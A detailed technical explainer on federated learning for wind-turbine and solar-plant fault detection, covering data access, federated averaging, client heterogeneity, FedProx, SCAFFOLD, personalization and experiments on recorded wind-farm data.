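# Federated learning for fault detection in wind and solar fleets, and the safety case for keeping operation data local

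## How fleets detect faults and how federated learning joins them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from several parties without any of them handing the data over. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to a central server. The server averages them and sends the result back to the parties. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). It was meant for phones, where people's typing and photographs were useful for training but often too private to collect.

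Operators of wind turbines and solar plants want models that detect a fault well before a machine breaks, but any one operator has seen few faults, a new site has hardly any history, and competitors rarely exchange data. Federated learning would let them learn from one another's machines without exchanging raw data. McMahan and colleagues argued that this also improves security, because if data never leaves the device, attackers can target only the device and not a cloud store as well. Applied to power plants, the argument implies that keeping data on site makes energy infrastructure safer. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the models are for and what information still travels between the sites.

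### What turbines and solar plants record

Operation data is whatever a plant measures and logs while it runs, including temperatures, power, alarms and maintenance notes. Much of it passes through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which staff use to monitor and control a plant remotely. A turbine's SCADA system typically stores ten-minute averages, or 52,560 rows a year. The number of columns varies widely between farms. *CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) presents data from 36 turbines at three wind farms, with 86 columns per turbine at an onshore farm in Portugal, 257 at an offshore farm in Germany and 957 at another German offshore farm.

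Each row also has a status code: normal operation, reduced power, idling, service, fault, or some other state. The codes help identify healthy periods, the only ones a model of healthy behaviour should train on. Gück and colleagues treat only two of the six codes as normal. They warn that the codes at the German farms may be inconsistent, because the system often logs a status only when it changes and a brief communication error can lose the entry.

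Ten-minute averages can also hide early signs of a fault. A worn gearbox bearing, one of the faults that matter most, changes how the gearbox vibrates long before the gearbox runs hot. *Privacy-Preserving Fleet-Wide Learning of Wind Turbine Conditions with Federated Learning* (2023) reports that accelerometers can detect such a fault early, whereas the SCADA temperature rises only at a late stage, when some damage may already have happened. SCADA data remains popular because it needs no extra sensors. Ice on the blades spoils their shape and cuts output, so it tends to appear in the data as too little power for the wind speed.

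Faults in a solar plant are electrical. Panels wired in series form a string, strings deliver direct current, and an inverter converts that to alternating current for the grid. Plants typically record voltage, current, output power, sunlight and panel temperature. *An unsupervised kernel norm monitoring for fault detection in a time series* (2026) sorts anomalies by whether they occur on the direct-current side, before the inverter, or on the alternating-current side, at its output. A broken connection in one string removes that string's share of the power, while a failed inverter can remove the output of every string connected to it.

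### Two kinds of model, and one alarm in numbers

A normal behaviour model predicts what a healthy machine's reading should be under current conditions. Staff compare the prediction with the measurement, and a lasting gap raises an alarm. *Probabilistic Multi-Layer Perceptrons for Wind Farm Condition Monitoring* (2024) lists earlier models of output power, generator temperature and gearbox-bearing temperature. A fault classifier instead trains on labelled examples of faults and returns the name of the fault, if there is one.

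Suppose a model predicts a bearing's temperature from rotor speed and power. Its typical error on healthy data (the root mean square error) is 4 °C, close to the 3.93 °C that the Bern researchers measured for turbines with plenty of training data. The operator sets the error threshold at three times that, 12 °C, and calls someone only after six readings in a row above it. The threshold rule and the readings below are invented for illustration.

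| Time | Predicted (°C) | Measured (°C) | Gap (°C) | Above 12 °C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 58 | 67 | 9 | no |
| 10:10 | 60 | 71 | 11 | no |
| 10:20 | 60 | 73 | 13 | first |
| 10:30 | 57 | 71 | 14 | second |
| 10:40 | 55 | 69 | 14 | third |
| 10:50 | 54 | 68 | 14 | fourth |
| 11:00 | 56 | 71 | 15 | fifth |
| 11:10 | 58 | 73 | 15 | sixth: alarm |

Between 10:20 and 10:50 the bearing cools by five degrees because the turbine is producing less, but the gap still grows. Someone watching only the temperature would see nothing odd, since 73 °C may be normal on a windy afternoon.

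Monitoring rules wait for repeated readings, six in this case, because healthy readings can exceed the threshold by chance. If the model's errors followed a bell curve, about 0.135% of healthy readings would exceed it, or some 71 a year for every turbine. This estimate is rough because real errors tend to cluster. *Normal behaviour models for wind turbine vibrations* (2017) also counts an anomaly only when the prediction error grows over several successive values.

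A degree or two of model error matters because the alarm threshold depends on it. With a typical error of 6 °C, the same rule would set the threshold at 18 °C, and the bearing in the table would trigger no alarm. Even a model with a small error will miss the fault if it trained on months in which the bearing was already failing, because it will predict a hot bearing. At the Portuguese farm, where the log gave only the start of each fault, Gück and colleagues marked the 14 days before every fault as abnormal to reduce that risk.

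Classifiers need examples of each fault, which are harder to get. Records from a turbine with a history of blade damage, for example, are of little use for recognising gearbox damage. *A review of federated learning in renewable energy applications* (Grataloup, Jonas and Meyer, 2024) gives this as the reason classifiers are relatively uncommon in practice. The *CARE to Compare* dataset was meant to include as many fault events as possible, but it has only 44, from 36 turbines and spread over different types of fault. Because these events were selected, the figure is not a failure rate. Joint training can therefore give a normal behaviour model data on a wider range of healthy operation, and a classifier examples of faults that have never occurred at its own site.

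### What an alarm is for

The alarm in the table is an example of detection, which means finding that something about the bearing is off. Diagnosis identifies the fault, perhaps poor lubrication or a damaged raceway. Predicting remaining useful life, which is harder still, means estimating how long the part will last. People easily confuse an early warning with this kind of forecast. *A Scalable Predictive Maintenance Model for Detecting Wind Turbine Component Failures* (Gigoni, Betti and colleagues, 2019) describes a SCADA-based system that was tested on past faults from 150 turbines in Italy and Romania and found anomalies up to two months before unscheduled downtime. The system then ran in real time for a year and detected several anomalies. Two months was the best case, and detecting an anomaly that early does not predict the date of the breakdown.

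Nearly all federated work on wind and solar faults covers detection and diagnosis. In their 2024 review, Grataloup and colleagues list predicting remaining useful life among the applications that researchers have barely explored. Landau (2026) proposes a version for aviation, in which several airlines jointly train a model to predict the remaining life of aircraft systems, each using its own data.

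All these models only advise people. A separate protection system shuts a turbine down when rotor speed, vibration or temperature passes a fixed limit. If the bearing in the table had a trip limit of, say, 90 °C, it would still have been 17 degrees below that limit at the time of the alarm. A turbine that has not tripped can be far from healthy. *Performance Fault Detection in Wind Turbines by Dynamic Reference State Estimation* (2020) describes about 15 hours in which a commercial turbine produced markedly less power than it should have, while its control system reported normal, fault-free operation. The paper presents its method as decision support for operators and maintenance staff.

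If a monitoring model misses a fault, staff lose their early warning, but the trip limit remains in place. A monitoring model is a poor substitute for a failed protection system because it works on ten-minute averages, and an overspeeding rotor must be stopped much sooner than that.

### Who holds the data, and why it stays put

A typical turbine involves a manufacturer, an owner, an operator (often the owner) and a service firm. According to the Bern researchers, only the manufacturer can see the condition data of every turbine of a given model. The others see, at most, data from their own turbines. Deutsche Windtechnik, an independent service firm with an obvious interest in the matter, says owners often lack the SCADA permissions they need to change settings, and calls the negotiation of the purchase contract crucial. Access to vibration data seems to be more restricted than access to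 SCADA data. Renewable Energy Magazine's *Wind sector must resolve data access issues* (2021), which relays a vendor's report, covers the twelve largest makers of condition-monitoring hardware, which together hold over 80% of the market. Only one gave turbine owners full access to the data, while four gave limited access and seven gave none.

The reasons people give for not sharing data are mostly commercial. Clifton, Barber and colleagues (2023) surveyed the industry and interviewed 44 experts for *Grand challenges in the digitalisation of wind energy*. They conclude that the technology for new data services generally exists already, and that the obstacles are more often reluctance to share, worries about competition and commercial interest. WindEurope (2024), the industry's European association, points to contracts and the fear of losing intellectual property. It adds that companies implement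 the data standards differently, which makes even shared data hard to use.

WindEurope's proposed classification shows how sensitive the industry considers operation data to be. The top class, "critical", covers national security, trade secrets and intellectual property. Operational and maintenance data is "confidential", so parties may share it under specific agreements. WindEurope allows organisations to classify their data differently. In its reply to an EU consultation a year later, WindEurope (2025) asked for protection of both trade secrets and critical infrastructure, and complained of conflicts between contracts and the EU's new rules on access to data. Security is therefore a concern, but not the main reason that turbine data stays where it is.

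Owners show the same caution when they release data. Before publishing the German data, Gück and colleagues removed the names of the farms, their locations and the turbine type, replaced most sensor names with numbers, scaled power to each turbine's rated output and shifted the dates by a random number of years.

New sites also have too little training data, a problem that contracts can't solve. A model trained on two weeks of summer data can't reliably predict how a turbine will behave in a winter storm. Gück and colleagues required at least a full year of data for every training set so that models could learn seasonal patterns. An older wind farm can also suddenly lack useful data, because a software update or a replaced component may change how a turbine normally behaves and make its past records misleading.

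### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging, the standard method, gets round the sharing problem by moving the model instead of the data. The participants are called clients, and the server that combines their work is the coordinator. A round goes like this:

1. The coordinator sends the current joint model to the clients. In the first round this is an untrained network with a structure that all of them use.
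2. Each client trains the model on its own data for a while, nudging the parameters in whatever direction reduces the prediction error.
3. Each client sends its new parameters back. This is the model update.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the result is the joint model for the next round.

In symbols, step 4 is

w = Σ (nᵢ / n) wᵢ

where wᵢ stands for the parameters from client i, nᵢ for the number of data points that client has, and n for the total over all clients.

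A toy example has three turbines and a model with two parameters, a and b: bearing temperature = a + b × power, with power in megawatts. The coordinator starts every turbine at a = 40 and b = 10. Turbines A and B each have most of a year's readings, while turbine C is new and has about ten weeks' worth.

| | Readings | Weight | a after local training | b after local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
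| Turbine A | 50,000 | 0.5 | 42 | 11 |
| Turbine B | 40,000 | 0.4 | 41 | 9 |
| Turbine C | 10,000 | 0.1 | 46 | 12 |
| Joint model | 100,000 | 1.0 | 42.0 | 10.3 |

The joint a is 0.5 × 42 + 0.4 × 41 + 0.1 × 46 = 42.0, and the joint b is 0.5 × 11 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.3. The next round starts from these values.

At 2 megawatts, turbine C's own model predicts 70 °C and the joint model predicts 62.6 °C. Ten weeks of warm weather may have skewed C's model, in which case the joint model is closer to the truth. Or C's bearing may run hotter than the others when healthy. The joint model's prediction would then be 7.4 °C too low, and a healthy bearing would already be more than halfway to a 12-degree alarm threshold. Averaging the models cannot distinguish the two cases, and it can fail badly when machines really do differ. Many studies therefore add fine-tuning, in which each client trains the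 finished joint model a little further on its own data.

For a straight-line model like this one, averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the predictions. This isn't true of neural networks, so it is a little surprising that the method works for them. McMahan and colleagues tested it by averaging two networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on a different set of 600 examples. The average was useless when the networks had started from different random parameters, but it beat both networks when they had started from the same ones. This is why every round of federated averaging begins with a common model.

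Step 2 can be short or long. Clients could send an update after every training step, but that would take many messages. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 by letting clients train longer between messages. In the Bern study, each turbine trained on its full data three times per round, and training stopped once the average error on held-back data had not improved for five rounds.

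### What leaves the site

Raw measurements, alarm logs and maintenance notes stay local. In every round, each participant sends the coordinator its model parameters and its number of data points, which the coordinator uses to weight the parameters. In the Bern study, each turbine also sent its error on held-back data. The researchers treated one of the ten turbines as public and used its data to choose the structure of the network. A real fleet would need someone to volunteer a turbine's data for this, or some other way to choose the structure.

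A model update can be large relative to the data used to train it. In *Wind Turbine Condition Monitoring Based on Intra- and Inter-Farm Federated Learning*, Grataloup, Jonas and Meyer (2025) trained a network whose layer sizes imply about 28,000 parameters. Their longest training period was twelve weeks, which gives at most 12,096 rows per turbine. With four measurements per row (wind speed, wind direction, outside temperature and bearing temperature), that is about 48,000 numbers. One update therefore contains more than half as many numbers as the training data, and after two rounds a turbine has sent more numbers than it kept local. The often-mentioned bandwidth saving applies to turbines that collect hundreds of gigabytes a day from fast sensors, but not to training on a handful of SCADA averages.

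McMahan and colleagues note that an update, whatever its length, can never contain more information than the data it came from and will generally contain much less. An attacker may still be able to recover part of that information. McMahan and colleagues also concede that the clients must place some trust in the server.

### Variants, and how far the field has got

A client can be a single turbine, a whole plant or a company, and the choice determines what problem federated learning solves. The ten turbines in the main Bern experiment stood in one wind farm, and the researchers assumed that they could not share data. That assumption is fair for testing an algorithm, but turbines with one owner can usually pool their data without federated learning. The case for the method is stronger when the clients belong to different companies, as in Landau's proposal for airlines.

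The coordinator is also optional, because clients can pass models directly to one another. Some of the solar studies in the 2024 review by Grataloup and colleagues work this way, which considerably reduced the amount of communication needed. Where there is a coordinator, *Privacy-Preserving Fleet-Wide Learning of Wind Turbine Conditions with Federated Learning* suggests that a regulator, the operators themselves or even the manufacturer could run it, and estimates that each turbine would need only a computer about as powerful as a laptop.

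The field is young. In 2023 the same authors knew of only one earlier federated study on wind farms, a blade-icing classifier by Cheng and colleagues. The 2024 review lists eight on turbine faults and condition monitoring, half of them about icing, and three on diagnosing solar faults. Researchers have since moved from single farms to several. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Fault Diagnosis for Multiple Wind Farms*, tested their method on data from Yunnan, Jiangsu and Shanghai. *A Behaviour-Aware Federated Forecasting Framework for Distributed Stand-Alone Wind Turbines* (2026) notes that studies with turbines as clients mostly deal with faults, while those with whole farms as clients mostly forecast power.

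The 2024 review recommends field tests with more clients. Irfan (2026) presents a federated framework for diagnosing turbine faults but leaves real-time deployment to future work.

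## What theory predicts when turbines and plants differ

Federated averaging trains one set of parameters to fit all clients well on average. A client with unusual machines can therefore end up with a worse model than it would have trained alone. How likely this is depends on how the clients differ, because some differences fade as data accumulates while others remain however long training runs.

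### How clients can differ

Su, Xu and Yang (2021), in *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx*, write each measurement at client i as

y = fᵢ(x) + noise

where x stands for the inputs, such as wind speed, y for the reading that the model should predict, such as bearing temperature, and fᵢ for the true relation between them at that client. Covariate shift means that the clients have different x but share one f. Concept shift means that f itself differs, so the same input leads to different outputs. Clients can also hold very different amounts of data. Classifiers face a further problem, which *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026) calls label shift: each client has examples of only some classes. For a fault classifier, this means that the clients have different mixes of faults.

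| Difference | Wind example | Solar example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Identical turbines on a windy coast and in a calm valley | Identical panels in Spain and in Norway |
| Concept shift | Two bearing designs, one of which runs hotter at the same wind speed | Dirty panels that yield less than clean ones in the same sunlight |
| Different fault mixes | One farm has had blade icing, the other only gearbox damage | One plant has had inverter failures, the other broken string connections |
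| Unequal data volumes | Ten years of records against ten weeks | A large plant that logs every string against a small one that logs only total output |

Covariate shift is the mildest of these differences. Su and colleagues proved that if clients differ only in their inputs and in how much data they have, federated averaging converges to the true relation. With concept shift, it converges to a compromise between the clients' relations, and part of the error never goes away. The proof assumes a model flexible enough to represent the true relation. A straight line fitted to a curved relation will differ between a windy site and a calm one, even if the turbines are identical.

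The kind of shift a fleet has also depends on the model's inputs. Dirty panels cause concept shift if the model receives only sunlight and panel temperature. If it also receives readings from a dirt sensor, the same plants differ only in their inputs.

Differences in fault mix can affect diagnosis even for faults that are well represented in training. *SeaCausal-FL* (2026), a study of marine engines, left one fault type at a time out of training and tested the classifier on the others. The results varied noticeably depending on which fault was missing.

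### Two farms, one model

Take two wind farms with different bearing designs. At a given wind speed, healthy bearings run at 30 °C at farm A and at 50 °C at farm B. Farm A holds 10% of the data and farm B 90%. The model's only input is wind speed, so it can't tell the farms apart and must output a single temperature m. Least squares, the usual training goal, picks the m that minimises

0.1 (m − 30)² + 0.9 (m − 50)²

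The derivative is zero where 0.1 (m − 30) + 0.9 (m − 50) = 0, which gives m = 3 + 45 = 48 °C. This is 2 °C too low for farm B and 18 °C too high for farm A. Each farm could have found its own temperature by training only on its own data.

With the 12-degree alarm threshold from the earlier bearing example, a bearing at farm A would have to exceed 60 °C, 30 degrees above its healthy temperature, to trigger an alarm. If the small farm were the hotter one, the model would predict 32 °C and every healthy bearing there would trigger an alarm. This problem is hard to see in the fleet-wide root mean square error, which is only 6 °C.

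Pooled training with the same input would also give 48 °C, so the failure isn't specific to federated learning. Both methods would do better with an input that identifies the farm or the bearing design.

Joining can still help when the differences are smaller. Su and colleagues define a client's federation gain as the factor by which joining reduces its error, so a gain above one means that joining helps. As an invented example, suppose the joint model is 3 °C off for a new turbine. Joining halves the error if the turbine's own model is 6 °C off after two weeks, but triples it if a year of data brings that model's error down to 1 °C. In their simulations, Su and colleagues found large gains for clients with little data and moderate differences from the rest. A new site therefore has the most to gain from joining, and it may do better to leave later.

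### Client drift

In the example above, 48 °C is the best that a shared model can do, and federated averaging finds it. In general, though, federated averaging can miss even the best shared model, because clients take several training steps between messages. During those steps, each client moves towards its own optimum. The average of the clients then moves towards the average of those optima, which usually isn't the optimum for all the data together. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this client drift in *SCAFFOLD*.

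A model with one parameter, b, can show this. It predicts how far a bearing's temperature rises above the outside air as b × power. The true b is 10 °C per megawatt at farm A and 20 at farm B. Both farms have the same number of readings, but A's turbines run at 2 megawatts and B's at 1, so a given error in b counts four times as much at A. The best joint value is (4 × 10 + 1 × 20) / 5 = 12. Suppose the coordinator already has this value, and each farm takes three steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1.

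| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm A | 12 | 11.20 | 10.72 | 10.43 |
| Farm B | 12 | 12.80 | 13.52 | 14.17 |
| Average | 12 | 12.00 | 12.12 | 12.30 |

After one step, the two farms' moves cancel out. After that, A slows down because it is close to its own optimum, while B keeps going, so the average drifts away from 12. Over many rounds, the average settles at about 12.6. It settles at 14.0 with ten steps per round, and at 15, the plain average of 10 and 20, if both farms train until they reach their own optimums in every round. At 2 megawatts, using 15 instead of 12 changes the predicted temperature by 6 °C.

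Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, proved that for least squares, averaging with more than one local step usually settles away from the joint optimum. The exception is when all clients have the same optimum, which they consider unrealistic. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that drift persists even if every client takes part in every round and uses all its data. Smaller steps reduce the drift but slow training.

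Their own method, SCAFFOLD, corrects each local step. Every client estimates the direction in which its own data pulls the model, and the coordinator averages these estimates. The client then adds the average minus its own estimate to each step. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) explains that an ideal correction makes all clients converge to the same optimum. In the example with b, that optimum would be 12. For the two farms at 30 and 50 °C, it would still be 48, so the correction doesn't help farm A.

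Drift may also matter less than the proofs suggest. Su and colleagues simulated a linear regression with 25 similar clients. With five or ten local steps, federated averaging never reached the joint optimum, but its estimates were almost as accurate as with one step.

### What FedProx can and can't fix

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed FedProx, which holds clients near the joint model while they train. In round t, client k minimises

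F_k(w) + (λ/2) ‖w − w_t‖²

Here F_k is the client's own training error, w is its parameters, and w_t is the joint model at the start of the round. λ (μ in the original) sets how strongly the second term pulls w toward w_t, and λ = 0 gives ordinary local training.

The pull reduces drift. In the example with b, farms that train to the end in every round settle at 15 without the pull and at 12.4 with λ = 10. Li and colleagues reported that FedProx improved test accuracy over federated averaging by an average of 22 percentage points in highly heterogeneous settings.

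Concept shift is another matter. For the two farms at 30 and 50 °C, let F_k(w) = ½ (w − m_k)², where m_k is the farm's healthy temperature. Setting the derivative of the FedProx objective to zero gives each farm's result:

w_k = (m_k + λ w_t) / (1 + λ)

The coordinator averages the two with weights 0.1 and 0.9:

w_{t+1} = (48 + λ w_t) / (1 + λ)

If w_t is 48, w_{t+1} is also 48 for any λ. A larger λ only slows the approach to 48. With λ = 1 and a start at 40, the next values are 44, 46 and 47. FedProx keeps farm A's model near the joint model, which is wrong for farm A.

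Farm A would do better to keep its own last local model than to use the average. With λ = 1, that model predicts (30 + 48) / 2 = 39 °C, which halves the error. *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) shows that FedProx amounts to federated averaging on a modified problem that other researchers had proposed for training personal models. Li and colleagues themselves call a single global model "ill-advised" when the clients' data is entirely unrelated.

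### Fine-tuning and private layers

To handle concept shift, the clients' models must be able to differ. The simplest way is for each client to fine-tune the joint model on its own data, which would move farm A's prediction from 48 °C back towards 30 °C. This assumes that the joint model is a useful starting point and that the client's data comes from healthy operation and is typical of future conditions. New sites, which need the joint model most, are the least likely to have such data. A client also can't fine-tune a classifier for a fault it has never had, and training on other faults may make the model worse at recognizing that one.

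*Maximizing Model Generalization for Machine Condition Monitoring* (Russell and Wang, 2023) describes a similar problem with domain adaptation, which trains a model to extract matching features from known machines and from a new, unlabelled one. The method assumes the two sets of data have a similar structure. If the new machine develops a new type of fault, forcing the features to match can make the model worse.

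As a compromise, clients can share the early layers of a neural network, which turn signals into features, and keep private the last layers, which turn the features into an answer. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) used this approach for machines from several factories in *Personalized Federated Learning for Multi-task Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery*. All machines trained the feature layers together, and each group of similar machines had its own layers for recognising unbalance, misalignment, bearing damage and friction. The design assumes that faults develop in the same way and produce the same basic vibrations in all the machines.

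*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on simulated jet engines. Four clients had 50 engines each. At two clients, the engines had only compressor wear, while at the other two they also had fan wear. The model predicted how many flight cycles an engine had left.

| Method | Error (cycles) | Share of the gap between local and pooled training closed |
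|---|---|---|
| Local training | 17.92 | 0% |
| Federated averaging | 17.95 | −0.7% |
| Different weights in the average | 17.49 | 10% |
| FedProx | 17.07 | 21% |
| Private last layers | 15.02 | 70% |
| Pooled training | 13.77 | 100% |

When all four clients had engines with the same type of wear, plain averaging closed 86% of the gap, so the different fault mixes explain most of its failure. FedProx's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

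The 70% figure probably overstates the benefit of private layers, because Mitra and colleagues scored clients with private layers only on their own kind of engine but scored local training on both kinds. By their approximate figures for each kind, private layers cut the error from about 15.0 to 14.7 cycles for clients with one type of wear and from about 18.0 to 15.4 for those with two. Private layers still did better than federated averaging, which did worse than local training for both groups.

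### Grouping similar clients

Clients can also split into groups that each train their own joint model. Farms A and B would then train in separate groups. The difficulty is telling which clients are similar without looking at their data.

Lu, Fink and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning with Uncertainty-Based Client Clustering for Fleet-Wide Fault Diagnosis*, solve this with models that estimate their own uncertainty. They use a type of network whose uncertainty grows as the input gets further from its training data. If A's model is very unsure about B's data, the two datasets are probably different. A round works as follows:

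1. Each client trains its model on its own data and uploads it.
2. Each client downloads all the other models, runs them on its own data and reports how uncertain each one was.
3. The server turns these reports into a table of similarities. A clustering algorithm then forms the groups and decides how many there should be.
4. The server averages the models within each group and sends each client its group's model.

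Lu and colleagues tested the method on three laboratory datasets of bearing vibrations, not on turbines. They divided each dataset among 12 clients, which had different operating conditions and mostly only one type of fault. Scenario 1 tested clients only on the fault types they had trained on. Scenario 2 tested them on all fault types, and scenario 3 did the same with unequal amounts of training data across clients. The table shows the average accuracy over the three datasets.

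| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 99.8% | 67.8% | 62.6% |
| Federated averaging | 98.8% | 98.5% | 93.2% |
| Grouping by similar parameters | 99.7% | 76.6% | 67.7% |
| Grouping by uncertainty | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.3% |

The paper's main gains, 5.1 points over federated averaging and 30.7 over grouping by parameters, come from scenario 3. In scenario 2, federated averaging provided nearly all the benefit, and in scenario 1 it was slightly worse than not cooperating.

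Grouping by parameters failed on one dataset because it put three clients without any outer-race faults (damage to the bearing's outer ring) into one group and four without inner-race faults into another. No client in either group could supply the missing examples, and all seven stayed at about two-thirds accuracy, identifying only two of the three classes. Grouping by uncertainty sorted the same clients by speed and load, so every group had examples of both faults. A real fleet may not divide into groups that each include every fault. These clients also had at least as many faulty recordings as healthy ones, which no wind farm has.

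Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more computing and that clients see one another's models, which may compromise privacy. With 12 clients, the method needs 132 model downloads per round, and with 400 it would need 159,600. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* adds that even exchanging similarity scores or group assignments can reveal more about a client's data than ordinary averaging does.

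*A Behaviour-Aware Federated Forecasting Framework for Distributed Stand-Alone Wind Turbines* groups 400 Danish turbines by summary statistics such as mean power, variability and the share of time at zero output. It forecasts power rather than detecting faults. Its test error was about 8% lower than with grouping by location, but the study reports no result for a single federated model across all 400 turbines, so it doesn't show that grouping is better than not grouping. On a subset of 51 turbines, training on pooled data gave less than half the error of the federated method. The study also suggests regrouping the turbines about every four months, because wear, maintenance and new control settings change how they behave.

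One of its seven groups consisted of two turbines that were almost permanently shut down. Such a group is useful for spotting broken machines, but a normal behaviour model trained on it would learn the fault as normal. Guo and colleagues avoided this by grouping machines on healthy data only. *A Federated Generalized Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Mixture Models* (2026) deals with fleets where nobody knows all the fault classes in advance. Each client sorts its unlabelled data into clusters and computes a margin of uncertainty around each, and the server looks for overlaps between clients.

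### What the convergence proofs leave out

Convergence theorems give conditions under which training approaches an optimum, and often how many rounds it needs. Many assume a convex loss, which has a single valley, like the squared errors in the examples above. Pathak and Wainwright's guarantees cover only this case. Neural networks have non-convex losses with many valleys. Li and colleagues and Karimireddy and colleagues cover non-convex losses, but the FedProx theorem guarantees only that the slope of the joint loss becomes small on average, which is also true at the bottom of a valley where the loss is still high.

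Many theorems for federated averaging and FedProx also limit how much clients may differ, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues proved that SCAFFOLD converges without any such limit. For FedProx, Li and colleagues measure these differences with B, the ratio of the typical slope of the clients' own losses to the slope of the joint loss. If all clients are the same, B is 1. For the two farms at 30 and 50 °C, B is 1.25 when the model predicts 40 °C and about 6 when it predicts 47 °C, and it grows without limit as the prediction approaches the optimum of 48 °C. The FedProx theorem therefore assumes a bound on B only at points some way from the optimum.

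For fault detection, the bigger problem is that the theorems concern the average loss over all clients, and Su and colleagues note that most of them cover only training error. A method that converges perfectly will still predict 48 °C for farm A. Low average loss is also a poor guide when faults are rare. If one record in a thousand shows a fault, a classifier that labels every record healthy is right 99.9% of the time. Guo and colleagues gave fault examples extra weight in training to counter this imbalance, but none of these theorems bounds how many faults a model will miss.

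## Experiments on recorded wind-farm data

Researchers have replayed stored data to try to find out how much real turbines differ and whether a joint model would beat the one an operator already uses, since convergence proofs can't establish either. They treat each turbine's records as a separate client and train as if the turbines were cooperating. Some of these experiments measure how well a model predicts healthy readings, while others use labelled faults, often from very few events.

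### Nine clients at one wind farm

The Bern experiment with ten turbines, which Jenkel, Jonas and Meyer published in 2023, was the first step in applying federated learning to normal behaviour models. The researchers used one turbine only to choose the network and the other nine as clients. Four clients had representative training data. The researchers cut the training data of the other five to four weeks each to imitate turbines with little history.

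The researchers trained two models. The first predicts power from wind speed. For this model, they limited the data-poor turbines' training data to the four weeks with the weakest wind, so it hardly covered strong winds. The second predicts the temperature of a gearbox bearing from rotor speed and power. For this one, they limited those turbines' training data to four consecutive weeks picked at random. The table gives the average root mean square error on later data.

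| | Local training | Joint model | Joint model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, 5 data-poor turbines | 0.231 MW | 0.125 MW | 0.117 MW |
| Power, 4 data-rich turbines | 0.104 MW | 0.113 MW | 0.104 MW |
| Bearing, 5 data-poor turbines | 4.29 °C | 4.34 °C | 4.10 °C |
| Bearing, 4 data-rich turbines | 3.93 °C | 4.16 °C | 3.92 °C |

For power prediction, plain averaging accounted for most of the improvement, because turbines of one type produce nearly the same power at the same wind speed. Bearing temperatures varied much more from turbine to turbine. Without fine-tuning, the joint model worsened temperature predictions for three of the five data-poor turbines and all four data-rich ones.

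Fine-tuning then brought only a small gain, partly because even the data-rich turbines had an error of 3.93 °C. It closed about half the gap between the error with four weeks of data and the error with a representative record. The remaining error probably has other causes. For instance, the model had no reading of the outside temperature, and adding more partners would not make up for that.

The researchers repeated both experiments at Penmanshiel, a Scottish wind farm with 14 identical turbines, seven of which they made data-poor. The power error of those seven fell from 0.188 to 0.037 MW after fine-tuning. The joint model raised their bearing temperature error from 6.10 to 7.21 °C, with increases at five of the seven turbines, and fine-tuning lowered it to 5.91 °C. An operator therefore can't assume that one temperature model will suit all turbines of the same type at the same site.

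The data-poor turbines also had earlier records that a new turbine would lack. Only their training data was cut to four weeks. The researchers put the rest of the earlier records in the validation set, which they used to decide when to stop fine-tuning and how many layers to fine-tune.

Computing time was not an obstacle. Training a bearing model took 43 seconds locally and just over ten minutes with federated learning, plus about 13 seconds for fine-tuning.

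### Three farms and four seasons

Grataloup and colleagues extended the work to twelve turbines, four each from Penmanshiel, Kelmarsh in England, and a Portuguese farm owned by the utility EDP. The turbines at Penmanshiel and Kelmarsh have the same manufacturer and rated power but different rotors, and their SCADA systems record the same variables. EDP's system is different, so the researchers used as inputs only wind speed, wind direction and outside temperature, which all three farms record.

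The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory of earlier steps. It took in the previous 24 hours of data, or 144 ten-minute averages of each input, and predicted the gearbox-bearing temperature at the end of that period. The earlier data help because a heavy gearbox warms up and cools down slowly.

The training data started on four dates, in December 2016 and in March, June and September 2017. From each date, the researchers trained models on one week of data, then two, and so on up to twelve. They tested every model on the four weeks after the twelfth. Each turbine trained alone, with the other three at its farm, or with the other eleven. The table shows the mean absolute error in °C, averaged over all seasons and training lengths. This measure is usually smaller than the root mean square error, so the figures aren't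 directly comparable with those from 2023.

| | Local | Within farm | Within farm, fine-tuned | Across farms | Across farms, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDP | 2.10 | 1.74 | 1.35 | 2.33 | 1.44 |
| Kelmarsh | 1.23 | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.81 | 0.65 |
| Penmanshiel | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.40 | 16.65 | 0.82 |
| All twelve turbines | 1.44 | 1.31 | 0.87 | 6.92 | 0.97 |

With fine-tuning, federated training within a farm cut the error by 40%, and training across farms cut it by about a third. Adding eight partners from other farms made the average result slightly worse. This is a problem for federated learning because the case for using it is strongest between companies, not among neighbouring turbines with one owner.

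### Penmanshiel's 16-degree error

Most of the 6.92 °C average error comes from one farm, Penmanshiel. Without it, the untuned model trained across farms would have averaged about 2.1 °C, still worse than the 1.7 °C for local training, but by much less.

The joint model predicted temperatures for Penmanshiel that were too close to those at the other two farms. In the periods that Grataloup and colleagues plotted, Penmanshiel's bearings ran at 25 to 35 °C, while those at the other farms ran at 40 to 60 °C. Penmanshiel also had little weight in the average, because about 30% of its SCADA data was missing, against 5% at Kelmarsh and 1% at EDP, and the researchers discarded every 24-hour window with a gap of more than an hour. A single two-hour outage can therefore remove a whole day of windows. EDP ended up with 50 to 60% of the training data.

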